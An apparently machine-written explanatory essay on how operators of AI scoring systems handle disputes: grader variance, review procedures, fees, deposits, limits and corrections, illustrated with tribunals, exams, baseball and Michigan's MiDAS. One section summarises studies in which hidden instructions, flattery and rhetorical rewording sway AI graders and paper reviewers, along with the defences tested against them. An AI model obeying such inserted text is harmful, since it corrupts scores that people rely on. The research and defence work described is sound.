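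The average of nine new scores has a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt{9} \approx 1.3$ points, so it nearly always puts Farah above the pass mark and Emil below it. Most students like Emil who still pass got a lucky first score and never filed a dispute. An operator can reduce these lucky passes by averaging nine scores for everybody from the start, which cuts Emil's chance of passing to 7%. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded programming homework with GPT-4.1 for \$0.11 per student per run, so nine runs would cost about a dollar per student.

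Luck also makes reviews look more useful than they are. When Emil fails, his first score averages 56 and a second score averages 58, so his score tends to rise by two points even though the first result was right. Luck may explain some of the gains in the Texas rescoring.

### How much AI graders vary

The standard deviation of 4 points is realistic for essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Repeated scores by the same model had a standard deviation of about 43 points, or 4% of the scale.

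Scores vary less when the task is more definite. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 handwritten geometry exams four times. The standard deviation across the four gradings was 0.52 points out of 40, and a student's highest and lowest scores differed by about one point on average.

Regrading can change the typical score only slightly but change a few people's scores a lot. *Explain Your Code* (2026) evaluated a system that examines students orally about programs they have written. When the model regraded 50 of these exams five times, the median gap between the highest and lowest score was one point, but in six exams it was 6 to 12 points. In those six, a half-point change on one answer could move the student's average into another band of the score table.

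Newer models don't necessarily grade more consistently. *Beyond Unit Tests* used AI models to grade 23 students' work five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65% of the students the same total every time, but GPT-5 did so for only 13%, and GPT-5 mini gave one student totals 6.5 points apart. The researchers could set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for GPT-4.1 but not for the GPT-5 models.

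Reducing the randomness in an AI's scoring doesn't make a score fairer. If Farah's essay gets 57 at a temperature of zero, it will probably get 57 every time, so she can't show that the score was unlucky. Averaging several scores removes some of the luck. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), for example, averages ten AI scores for each answer.

But averaging can't correct a model that is consistently too harsh. In Sunkavalli's test, the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, and moving to a newer version of a model shifted scores by up to 133 points. If the reviewing model marks 2 points too low on a 100-point scale, Farah's average falls to 60, and she loses half her disputes no matter how many scores the operator averages.

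In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), researchers had a second model, Claude Fable 5, regrade 40 chat-based exams using only the transcripts and the marking guide. It gave the same grade as the first model in 35% of cases and came within one grade in 80%. The first model had given the top grade to 20 students, and Fable 5 gave it to two. A student who disputed a second-best grade would have had little chance of a higher one from Fable 5, even if the first model had marked them more harshly than their classmates.

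The operator therefore has to put both models on the same scale before using one to review the other. Sunkavalli took essays that humans had already marked, measured how far each model's scores were from the human marks, and corrected for the difference. With 100 such essays, the models' typical error fell from 191 points to 160. The correction removed each model's general harshness but not its misjudgements of particular essays. The human marks came from practice websites and were imperfect, which inflates the remaining error. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five version changes.

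Telling a model to be strict is a risky way to keep it from giving in. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested AI graders on 570 students' computer-vision exams, each marked by two humans. A short instruction to be a strict grader made 14 of 17 openly available models useless, and three of them stopped grading altogether. On a second exam, the same kind of instruction made ten models worse and seven better. An instruction to put accuracy first worked in Pulipaka and colleagues' conversations, but an operator should test even that wording on marked work before using it.

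### Text written to sway an AI reviewer

People being assessed can also address the reviewer directly. A language model receives both its instructions and the submitted document as text, so it may mistake part of the document for an instruction, whether or not human readers can see that part. Text can also influence a score without giving instructions. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) lists flattery, pity and appeals to authority among seven kinds of persuasion that can raise an AI grader's scores.

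Current defences catch only some manipulation. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested five grading models on real student answers to 30 questions. They tried warning the grader about manipulation and having a separate model screen the answers. Even then, a simple instruction that a student could reuse on any question could still raise scores. When a grader followed an inserted instruction, its explanation of the score often mentioned it, so an operator should also screen the explanations.

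Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* that inserted instructions succeeded up to 80% of the time against commercial AI reviewers of scientific papers. Their defence splits a paper into paragraphs and figures and compares each piece with known examples of manipulation, since a single bad sentence is easy to miss in a long document. It flagged no honest papers in their tests, but it can only recognise text that resembles those examples. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes another check, which finds hidden text by comparing what a page displays with what software extracts from it. The paper also reports that one detector became less effective once attackers adapted to it.

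An honest person can set off these filters, for example by submitting an essay about how to manipulate AI graders. A flag should therefore send the case to a human reviewer and not count as proof of cheating.

Filters can't catch good writing, which can change an AI reviewer's score even when the content stays the same. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI tools rewrite 120 scientific papers without changing the methods or results. Drawing more attention to the existing results raised scores by 0.29 points on average, and by as much as 0.93 for one combination of rewriter and reviewer. Playing the results down lowered scores by 0.30. A strict reviewing prompt lowered scores in general but didn't consistently make reviewers less sensitive to wording. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that cautious wording lowered a paper's score by 0.39 points,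 and that telling the reviewer the paper came from a little-known institution lowered it by 0.72.

A dispute channel can favour people who write well or use a good AI tool. The operator can reduce this advantage by removing names and institutions and having one model list the claims and evidence in a fixed form, which is all the reviewer sees. Someone could still sway the model that fills in the form, but that model doesn't award any points.

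### Human reviewers who see the first score

A human reviewer can ignore an instruction hidden in a document but may still trust the AI's assessment too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists got 79.7% of cases right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists got 82.3% and 45.5% right, respectively.

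These gaps exaggerate the harm, because a correct suggestion also helps a radiologist who would otherwise have made a mistake. The radiologists also had no patient telling them that the suggestion was wrong. But if reviewers in the first example overturned only 20% of the wrong rejections they saw, instead of 80%, the channel would correct 300 errors instead of 1,200. Total errors would be 4,700 instead of 3,990, even if the same deference stopped reviewers from overturning any correct rejections.

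Other studies find much less deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who received AI advice and found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases, meaning errors that the pathologists would probably not have made without the AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also reports that judges often override such advice, perhaps sometimes because of their own biases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An operator should therefore measure it among its own reviewers.

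Reviewers can avoid relying too much on the AI's assessment by reaching their own decision first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied on an AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. An AI's explanations can also make people rely on it too much, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. The reviewer of Aisha's mortgage should therefore see which debt figure the bank used, because checking it against the lender's record takes a minute. A lecturer who re-marks an essay should not see the machine's comments first. AI reviewers need the same precautions, since *Trusting the Tool* found that AI systems looking for security flaws in software also defer to automated tools' reports.

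Humans who don't see the first score also disagree with one another. On the computer-vision exam, two human graders differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average, while the best AI grader's average error was 1.64. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an extreme example from Thailand's bar exam, in which three examiners gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 points. Three AI graders gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave 1 point thought leaving out the decisive section of the law was fatal, while another excused the omission because the answer implied that section. Averaging the marks wouldn't settle that disagreement. Somebody has to decide what the marking guide requires and apply the decision to everyone.

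Human review also takes time. At ten minutes each, the 5,300 disputes in the first example take about 880 hours. If easier filing raises the number to 39,500 and the operator hires no more reviewers, they have 80 seconds for each. TransUnion's staff had about 32 seconds per disputed entry in 2021. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make pathologists show automation bias more often, but when they did, it made them follow the wrong advice more closely. A rushed reviewer who sees the first score may do little more than approve it.

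### A recommended review procedure

The operator should use AI to find the disputes where human judgement matters most, and give its human reviewers enough time for those. For a score with a pass mark, the procedure could work like this:

1. **Sort the disputes.** Check disputed facts with an independent source, and send complaints about the rule to someone who can change it. The remaining steps are for disputes about judgement.
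2. **Take one written objection.** Let the person attach evidence, but don't let them converse with the reviewer. Keep the original work separate from the objection.
3. **Screen the text.** Remove names and look for hidden text and instructions. Send anything suspicious to a human.
4. **Rescore the original work.** Use a separate model that the operator has checked against human marks. It shouldn't see the first score or the objection. Average about nine scores.
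5. **Decide which cases need a human.** On the marked sample, measure how far the model's average usually is from the human mark, and use that distance as a margin. If the new average is above the pass mark by more than the margin, pass the person. If it is below by more than the margin and there is no new evidence, uphold the result, but have humans check a random share of these cases. Send all other cases to a human, along with any in which a mistake would do serious harm.
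6. **Have the human decide without the score.** The reviewer marks the work using the published guide and records the mark and the reasons. Mix in some undisputed work that passed, because a reviewer who sees only disputes knows that every piece failed.
7. **Show the reviewer the rest.** The reviewer now sees the first score, the new average and the objection, and may change the mark only by pointing to a criterion or a piece of evidence. If the reviewer's mark and the new average would lead to different results, a second human marks the work in the same way.
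8. **Make the result binding.** Reopen the case only for evidence that the person couldn't have sent before. (The next section covers limits on the number of disputes.)

The reasons in step 6 matter even when the mark is right. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, argues that a grading method must apply a stated standard and justify its result, not just agree with human graders. The reasons also let a student see whether the reviewer understood the objection.

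With a margin of 5 points, a human would usually review both Emil's and Farah's cases, since their averages are only 2 points from the pass mark. A lecturer's single mark can easily be wrong by that much, so the procedure will still fail some students like Farah and pass some like Emil. If the reviewers still disagree, the operator should choose the result that would do less harm if wrong. For a student who would lose a university place, that is usually a pass.

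## Setting fees, limits and penalties for disputes

A reviewer can spend ten careful minutes on each dispute only if most people with accurate assessments don't file one. Operators can discourage them by charging fees, limiting the number of disputes, requiring paperwork or punishing lies. Each of these measures also discourages some people whose assessments are wrong, and evidence from tribunals, exams, benefit offices and baseball suggests who those people are.

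### How a refundable deposit sorts people

Suppose an operator takes a deposit $D$ from everyone who files a dispute, returns it to those who win and keeps it from those who lose. If winning is worth $G$ to a person who has a chance $p$ of winning, filing is worthwhile on average when

$$p\,G > (1-p)\,D, \quad \text{or} \quad D < \frac{p}{1-p}\,G.$$

Suppose winning a dispute is worth 100 and only losers forfeit their deposit. A wronged person who wins 80% of the time will file at any deposit below 400, while a rightly assessed person who wins 10% of the time will file only if it is below about 11. Any deposit between these amounts deters only the second person. A nonrefundable fee does the same only between 10 and 80, because the wronged person pays it every time instead of just the 20% of the time they lose.

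A bad reviewer narrows the range of workable deposits. If a reviewer trusts the AI too much and overturns only 20% of wrong assessments, the upper limit falls from 400 to 25. If coaching also gives rightly assessed people a 20% chance of winning, any deposit that deters them will deter wrongly assessed people too. An operator that keeps lost deposits earns more when its reviewers reject more disputes, so the money should go to somebody else, such as a charity that helps people file.

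People also decide whether to dispute based on what they think their chances are. A wronged job applicant who doesn't know how the hiring model works might put her chance of winning at 40% and pay a deposit of at most 67. An overconfident student who deserved his mark might put his at 50% and pay up to 100. He would therefore pay any deposit that she would. The operator can help both judge their chances more accurately by publishing how often disputes like theirs succeed.

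Deposits work worst for poor people. Someone with 30 in the bank can't pay a deposit of 50, however good their case. Others can pay the deposit but can't afford to lose it. If losing 50 would make a tenant miss the rent, it may hurt as much as losing 500 would hurt a richer person. For a wronged tenant in that position, an 80% chance of gaining 100 isn't worth a 20% chance of losing the equivalent of 500, so the tenant doesn't dispute the assessment.

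Finally, the deposit has to rise with the value of the dispute, because people have different amounts at stake. A deposit of 50 suits disputes worth 100. But it wouldn't deter a rightly assessed person with 1,000 at stake, who would pay up to 111, and it would deter a wronged person with 10 at stake, who would pay at most 40.

### When filing costs almost nothing

Even when disputes were free to file, writing one used to take an evening, which deterred some people whose assessments were correct. Someone with a 10% chance of winning £100 gains £10 on average, so they won't file if they value their evening at £15. If an AI tool writes and files the dispute for a few pence, filing becomes worthwhile for them.

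A business can do the same in bulk. If it files 1,000 meritless disputes and wins 100 of them, its clients gain 10,000 at almost no cost. A deposit of 12 per dispute would turn that into a loss, because the 900 failed disputes would cost 10,800 in forfeited deposits.

The same tools help people the paperwork kept out. A wrongly rejected pensioner who needed \$900 worth of time and help to file may now need only a few dollars' worth. In principle, an operator could drop the paperwork and rely on a deposit, which on average costs a wronged person less than someone who was assessed correctly.

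Suppose winning a dispute is worth 100. If AI coaching raises a weak case's chance of winning from 10% to 30%, the smallest deposit that deters it rises from 11 to 43, which fewer wronged people can afford. At the same odds, a deposit also deters individuals more than bulk filers, because a business with 1,000 disputes can treat lost deposits as a running cost, while a person with one dispute risks the deposit on a single outcome.

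### Flat fees: UK employment tribunals, 2013 to 2017

Employment tribunals in Britain decide claims against employers over matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Bringing a claim was free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees of £390 for simple claims and £1,200 for complex ones, partly to shift costs from taxpayers to users and partly to discourage weak claims.

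After the government introduced employment tribunal fees, the number of claims fell by 66% to 70% and stayed down, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). The Ministry of Justice's *Review of introduction of fees in employment tribunals* (2017) estimated that, without fees, an improving economy would have cut individual claims by about 8%. Before introducing the fees, the government had assumed that each £100 charged would reduce claims by 1% to 5%. Even at 5%, simple claims would have fallen by only about 20%. Simple claims fell more than complex ones, although their fee was a third as high.

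The fees do not seem to have kept out mainly weak claims, because the remaining claims succeeded less often. In the Ministry's figures, the share that succeeded fell from 16% just before the fees to 12% six months later, and had recovered only to 13% by 2015. The share that failed rose from about 20% to over 30%, though that trend began before the fees. Law Gazette, counting only claims that succeeded at a hearing, reported a fall from 11% in 2012/13 to 6% in late 2015. These are imperfect measures of quality because most claims are settled or withdrawn. But the share settled or withdrawn fell too, so it is unlikely that success rates fell because more strong claims were settling. The government accepted in court that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases were going ahead.

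The fees filtered claims mainly by size, so they could deter a strong claim for a small sum but not a weak claim for a large one. A tribunal could order a losing employer to refund the fee, but only about half of successful claimants received their award in full, and about a third received nothing. Suppose half of the winners get both the award and the refund, and the other half get neither. A worker with an 80% chance of winning £500 in unpaid wages then loses £34 on average by paying £390 to claim it. A worker with a 20% chance of winning £14,000 for discrimination gains £320 on average, even after paying the higher fee for discrimination claims.

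The awards changed as we would expect from this example. Among successful race discrimination claims, the share worth less than £3,000 fell from 34% to 8% in three years, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760.

Waivers for poor claimants helped little. The government had expected 77% of claimants to get a full or partial waiver, but by 2016 only about 29% did. Anyone with £3,000 in savings got nothing, even if the savings were a redundancy payment from the employer they wanted to sue. The Ministry estimated that between 3,000 and 8,000 people a year failed to settle and then didn't claim because, they said, they couldn't afford to. It suggested that some of them might have been able to cut other spending to pay the fee. The court considered a single mother earning about £27,000, who would have had to go two months without buying clothes or any other non-essentials to bring a simple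 claim. It ruled that fees must be affordable in practice, and struck down the existing ones in July 2017.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that tribunals accepted 109,685 claims in the financial year when the fees ended, 24% more than the year before. Fewer claimants won unfair dismissal awards that year, but we can infer little about the new claims from this, because cases take about six months and many of the new ones were still undecided.

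Some employers reportedly put off settlement talks to see whether the worker would pay the fee. The operator of a dispute channel could do the same by rejecting every first complaint and waiting to see who pays for a second look. To keep it from profiting this way, the operator should have to refund the deposit from its own funds, plus an extra amount, whenever it turns out to have been wrong.

### Charging professional filers: the UK Financial Ombudsman Service

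The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial companies. Consumers can file complaints for free, but some use claims firms or lawyers, who usually take a share of any compensation. These representatives filed about 103,000 of the 220,000 complaints made between April and December 2024. For each complaint, the financial company paid a fee of about £650 even if it won. Legal Futures' *Lawyers and CMCs face £250 fee to complain to Financial Ombudsman* quotes the Treasury's concern that claims firms could "weaponise" these fees to push companies into settling.

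Since April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service has charged professional filers £250 per case and credited back £175 if the complaint succeeds. For the first year, each filer's first ten cases were free. The Service's *Charging professional representatives* (2026) reports the results, excluding complaints about car loan commission so that their volume wouldn't distort them.

| | Year before the charge | First year of the charge |
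|---|---|---|
| Cases from professional filers | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Cases from consumers directly | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Professional filers' success rate | 25% | 37% |
| Consumers' success rate | 35% | 30% |
| Professional filers' closed cases that they had abandoned | 19% | 1% |

The first-year success rates cover only nine months, and 38% of the professional filers' cases were still open. Even so, unlike the tribunal fees, the charge clearly left a better set of cases than before, and almost nobody abandoned them.

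But good cases went missing too. If the quality of potential complaints hadn't changed, between about 11,000 and 19,000 of the 78,000 missing cases would have succeeded, or between one in seven and one in four. (The lower figure assumes that the success rate leaves out abandoned and withdrawn cases.) Consumers who filed for themselves don't appear to have made up for this. They brought 14% more cases, up from 156,533 to 178,215, but their success rate fell from 35% to 30%, so slightly fewer cases succeeded. Some people who didn't file may have settled with their bank, and the kinds of complaint may have changed.

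The Ombudsman concludes that the evidence doesn't suggest access to justice has fallen. In its surveys, the share of users from working-class and non-working households rose from 41% to 49%, although the share with incomes of up to £20,000 fell from 20% to 17%. These figures suggest that poorer people can still reach the service, but they don't show whether people who would have needed a claims firm now reach it.

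Claims firms told the Ombudsman that they were dropping low-value cases, and the charge explains why. A firm that takes a quarter of the compensation on a £1,000 complaint makes £175 after the charge if it wins and loses £250 if it doesn't, so it needs a 59% chance of winning to break even. On a £4,000 complaint, it needs only 21%. A charge proportional to the amount claimed would avoid this. The firms also complained about having to pay up front, and since April 2026 most of them have paid only when a case closes.

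A charge like this depends on the operator knowing who is a professional. A firm could split itself into many small ones to collect the free cases, or give its clients an AI tool that writes complaints they can file themselves for free. The operator can make splitting harder by counting firms with the same owners as one. It can't do much about the tool, and perhaps shouldn't, since a consumer who files with software keeps all of the compensation.

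### Refundable fees with a risk of a lower result: exam re-marking in England

Schools in England can ask an exam board to review the marking of a paper. The boards charge a fee per paper, typically tens of pounds, and refund it if the overall grade changes. The reviewer can also lower the mark, so in theory a student with a weak case could lose both money and marks.

Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), from England's exams regulator, shows that challenging a grade rarely lowers it. Schools challenged 243,150 grades in the summer 2025 GCSEs, the exams that students take at about 16. About 58,500 grades (24%) went up and 230 (0.1%) went down.

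Reviewers were willing to take marks away, lowering about 11% of the marks they reviewed and raising 26%. But a quarter of the challenged grades were a 3, one short of the 4 that students often need for further study. Schools probably pick papers that fall just below a boundary, and a student who loses two marks there still has a 3. Emil, who averages 58 with a pass mark of 60, has equally little to lose. The risk of a lower score can deter people only where every point counts, for example if a credit score sets an interest rate. There, it also deters people like Farah, who deserves a better score but knows that markers vary.

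The refund doesn't seem to have steered schools toward stronger cases either. Schools requested reviews for 7.2% of entries in one English language paper and 7.8% in one economics paper. Reviewers changed the mark in 17% of the English reviews and 76% of the economics ones. A changed mark doesn't always change the grade, so the gap in refunds may be smaller. Still, schools seem to request reviews where a grade matters, not only where marking goes wrong.

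Students can't ask for a review themselves. One advantage is that a teacher knows how far the mark is from the boundary and can stop a hopeless request. But two students with the same marks may get different answers if one school has money for reviews and the other asks parents to pay. The fee is most likely to deter students whose school or family can't risk paying it.

Refunding fees only when a grade changes is also unfair to people who prove a mistake but keep the same grade. Reviews changed 37% of the GCSE marks they covered, but only 24% of the challenged grades. Aisha would lose her deposit under this rule, because correcting the bank's mistake wouldn't get her the mortgage. An operator should refund the deposit whenever it finds that it made an error.

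### A scarce number of challenges: baseball in 2026

In baseball, an umpire calls a ball or a strike on each pitch the batter doesn't swing at. Since the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher in Major League Baseball can challenge the call, and a camera system decides. Here a machine reviews a human's assessment. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). A team with none left gets one more in each extra inning.

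This rule costs no money, yet it favours people with good cases. Someone who wins a share $p$ of their disputes and may lose $k$ of them before being shut out can file, on average,

$$\frac{k}{1-p}$$

disputes. With two allowed losses, a person who wins 80% of the time gets ten disputes, and one who wins 10% of the time gets about two.

In the first season, the cameras overturned 54% of challenged calls (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*). In Baseball Reference's count of 4,452 challenges, catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 47% and pitchers 35%. Pitchers made only 92 challenges, which suggests that teams learned, or decided in advance, to leave challenges to the players who judge pitches best. In the early weeks, the two teams together made just over four challenges a game, according to Yardbarker's *2026 MLB ABS Challenge Rankings* (2026).

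Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so the 54% isn't the umpires' error rate. A limit also leaves known errors standing. Baseball's official statistics site counts "overturns not taken", wrong calls that a player let pass while the team still had a challenge left. Teams with the same limit can get different results. By Blum's account, the Cincinnati Reds gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost 13.4.

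The players who held back were unsure of the call, and they weren't poorer or less educated than the rest. But baseball suits a limit unusually well. Each team faces many calls in a game, most of them minor, and can save its challenges for those that matter. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that teams used the system more in the playoffs, when the stakes were higher. Someone whose benefit claim fails has only one dispute, and it matters enormously. A limit of two lost challenges wouldn't deter a dishonest claimant who needs to file only once.

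The rule suits people who receive many assessments, such as online sellers, video makers and doctors who ask insurers for approval. It also needs a reliable reviewer. If reviewers overturned only 20% of wrong assessments, a wronged seller would get 2.5 disputes on average instead of ten. Even with a good reviewer, one wronged seller in 25 would lose their first two disputes and have none left, so the allowance should renew about once a month.

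### Paperwork as a deterrent

Many organisations charge nothing for claims but discourage them by making the process tedious. Economists have sometimes defended this on the grounds that only people who need help will put up with the trouble. Deshpande and Li (2019) tested the idea on disability benefits in the United States in *Who Is Screened Out?*

When the Social Security Administration closes a local office, people nearby have to apply for disability benefits without staff help, travel further or queue at a busier office. Deshpande and Li compared areas that had lost their office with areas that would lose theirs later. After a closure, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%.

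If the extra trouble had put off mainly weak applicants, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply in an area and half of them qualify. A closure then means 100 fewer applications (10%) and 80 fewer recipients (16%). If all 80 were among the people who didn't apply, 80% of those put off would have qualified, compared with 50% of applicants overall. Some of the 80 may instead have applied without help and been rejected because they filled in the form badly, which is no better.

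The losses were largest among people with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions. Congestion at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than distance. An unanswered helpline can therefore deter people from filing a dispute as much as a long form can.

AI tools make paperwork an even worse way to limit disputes. A program can fill in a 20-page form as easily as it clicks through the CFPB's warning pages, so long forms now mostly stop honest people who don't have the program. Operators should ask only for information the reviewer will use.

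### Limits and identity checks

Limits on the number of disputes work best when they target repetition. Accepting one dispute per assessment, and reopening it only for new evidence, stops a shop from sending the same appeal every day. People who have received many wrong assessments can still dispute each one.

The operator can also limit how many disputes one person has open at once. With three open disputes and a decision within 30 days, a person can file about 36 a year, which is enough for nearly everyone but too few to be useful to a bulk filer. A victim of identity theft might need to dispute 40 false accounts, so the operator should count disputes with the same cause as one. The limit has to lapse if the operator misses its deadline, because otherwise it could block new disputes by delaying decisions.

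A limit on disputes per person does little if one person can file under many names. The operator of a scoring system already knows whom it has scored, so it can print a one-time code on each decision letter and require the code with any dispute. A bulk filer with only a list of names then can't file, while an honest person, or a relative or AI tool acting for them, needs only the letter. The operator also doesn't have to collect identity documents that might leak, as Discord's did. Someone who has lost the letter can have a new code sent to the address on file. Someone whose address on file is wrong needs another way to prove who they are, such as a phone call or a visit. Otherwise their dispute would be rejected, as when TransUnion dismissed Rebecca Sheppard's certified letter as not coming from her.

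Codes don't work for reports about other people, since anyone may report a post. Platforms have to judge the people who file these reports by their record, as the DSA requires before they suspend someone.

### Penalties for proven falsehood

Losing a dispute doesn't show that someone lied. In the FTC's credit-report study, some people disputed accounts they later recognised as their own. If false statements had carried a fine, many honest people would also have kept quiet about real errors.

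The obvious safeguard is to start with a warning and punish only repeat offenders. This works on sellers and claims firms, who will be back. It doesn't work on somebody who forges a payslip once for a single loan. Without a penalty for the first offence, even auditing every claim may not deter them. The penalty should therefore depend on what the person did as well as how often:

1. **The operator can't confirm the claim.** There is no penalty, and the person can send other evidence.
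2. **A statement is false, but nothing shows that the person knew.** The operator rejects the claim, explains why and returns the deposit if the person withdraws the statement.
3. **The issuer confirms that a document is forged.** The person loses the claim and the deposit, and pays a fixed penalty even for a first offence. Somebody other than the operator caps the amount.
4. **A professional filer or frequent user does it again.** For a year, the operator audits all their disputes and demands an independent record for each.

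Nobody should lose the right to dispute altogether, because an operator can make a real mistake about a forger too.

Before any penalty, the accused person needs to see the evidence, have time to answer it and get a decision from someone who wasn't involved in the audit. Suppose an operator audits 10,000 honest disputes and wrongly finds forgery in 1% of them, accusing 100 innocent people. If the second reviewer contacts the issuer again and catches nine in ten of these mistakes, ten people would still be wrongly accused. The second check has to use a different contact or record, because the same clerk may look up the wrong employee twice.

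AI tools create a new kind of honest mistake. Because many disputes claim that a bill never arrived, a tool that drafts a dispute may add that claim even when the person didn't make it. The operator can reduce these mistakes by listing the two or three facts the decision depends on and having the person confirm each one before filing. A claims firm that files for clients should itself pay the penalty for anything it invents.

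### Matching the instrument to the threat

For most channels, the first dispute of an assessment should be free. People should file with a code from the decision letter and be limited to one dispute per assessment. If there are more free disputes than the reviewers can handle, or the person wants a further review after losing, the operator can take a deposit that rises with the amount at stake. It should automatically waive the deposit for people its records show are poor, and refund it if it finds any error or misses the deadline. Only identified bulk filers should pay from the start.

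| Instrument | Threat it suits | Harm to honest users | Way to reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Very few, since it removes small claims, not weak ones | Deters poor people and those with little at stake | Use a refundable deposit instead |
| Refundable deposit | Cheap, hopeless disputes by individuals | Deters people who are poor, unsure or facing a bad reviewer | Scale it to the stake, waive it for the poor, refund it for any error |
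| Charge on professional filers | Bulk filing by claims firms | Leaves some people with small, good claims without help | Keep direct filing free, charge in proportion to the claim |
| Risk of a lower score | Speculative requests where every point counts | Frightens people whose true score is close to the current one | Average several scores before lowering any |
| Limited number of losses | Repeated weak disputes by people with many assessments | Shuts out people who lose by bad luck | Renew the allowance regularly |
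| Paperwork | None, once AI tools can do it | Deters people with little time or education | Ask only for what the reviewer will use, and offer help |
| One dispute per assessment | Trying again until a reviewer slips | Hurts people who left out their best evidence | Reopen for evidence they couldn't have sent before |
| Limit on open disputes | Floods that overwhelm reviewers | Slows victims of many errors | Count errors with one cause as one dispute |
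| Code from the decision letter | Filing in other people's names | Blocks people whose address on file is wrong | Offer a phone call or a visit |
| Penalty for a proven forgery | False evidence | Punishes innocent people when an audit is wrong | Require proof from the issuer, a chance to reply and a second decision-maker |

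## Acting on corrections without letting disputes steer the system

Suppose Dora proves that she paid off the \$4,000 card debt, and the credit bureau deletes the entry. By then a lender may have charged her more for a car loan because of the entry, and other companies may hold copies of the old report. The card company may also send the same wrong entry again next month. The bureau has to deal with all of this to fully correct Dora's case. It also has to decide whether her dispute should change how the system treats anybody else.

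### Repairing one person's case

Correcting a record doesn't automatically change a score, so the operator should rerun the assessment with the right facts and then look up every decision that relied on the old result. Dora's car lender can recalculate her interest rate and refund the difference. Other harm is harder to undo. A student who wins a dispute over a failed exam may already have lost a university place, and may need a place the following year or compensation. The operator can trace these decisions only if it keeps a list of who received each result.

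European and American law differ on when a correction must be passed on. Under Article 19 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), an organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A US credit bureau has to notify recent recipients only if the consumer asks and names them. The European default is better, because people often don't know where their score went. But Dora may not want a company that once turned her down for a job to hear about her again. An operator could give her a few days to remove names from the list, then automatically send the correction to the rest.

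The correction also has to reach the source of the error. If the card company's records still show the debt, its next update could put the entry back. The U.S. Code therefore requires the bureau to tell the lender about a deletion and to maintain reasonable procedures to keep the entry from reappearing. This seems to work, since deleted entries seldom came back in the FTC's follow-up study.

A model can repeat an error of judgement even when every record is correct. The hospital's model will rate the vegan with thalassaemia as likely to suffer chronic fatigue each time it assesses him. The hospital should attach the reviewer's finding to his record so that later assessments take it into account. This protects him without changing the scores of other vegans, most of whom the model may rate correctly.

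### Finding people who never complained

If the card company made the same mistake with 3,000 customers, most of them probably won't dispute it. Under the *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, a firm must look for causes that complaints have in common and correct them where reasonable. It should also consider redress for affected customers "who have not complained".

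The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) lists what a firm should find out about a problem, including its root cause, how long it has lasted and how many others it affected. The investigation may show that nobody needs compensation. One firm traced a surge of complaints to a system change that had temporarily locked customers out of their accounts, found no tangible harm and took no further action.

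Michigan's experience shows how many errors a dispute channel can miss. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims, and for nearly two years the system issued many fraud findings without human involvement. The agency later reviewed the unappealed fraud cases from that period, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

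| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, not appealed | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator, not appealed | 22,589 | 44% |
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | Not part of the review |

The review reversed about 44,100 findings. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about one wrong finding in ten. The cases involved 49,910 people, and the agency said it was refunding more than \$20.8 million. Sending a case to an investigator didn't guarantee a correct finding, though the investigators may have received different kinds of cases.

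In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, so they owed the overpayment but not the fraud penalty. In others, an employer had reported a quarter's wages, and the agency later discovered that the person hadn't earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. Someone who earned \$9,000 in January and lost the job in February could appear to be committing fraud in March. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that suggest another fault, in which a problem importing data often left the system without information it needed. Once an agency knows of a fault like these, it can search its files for every case with the same gap in the data, including those nobody appealed.

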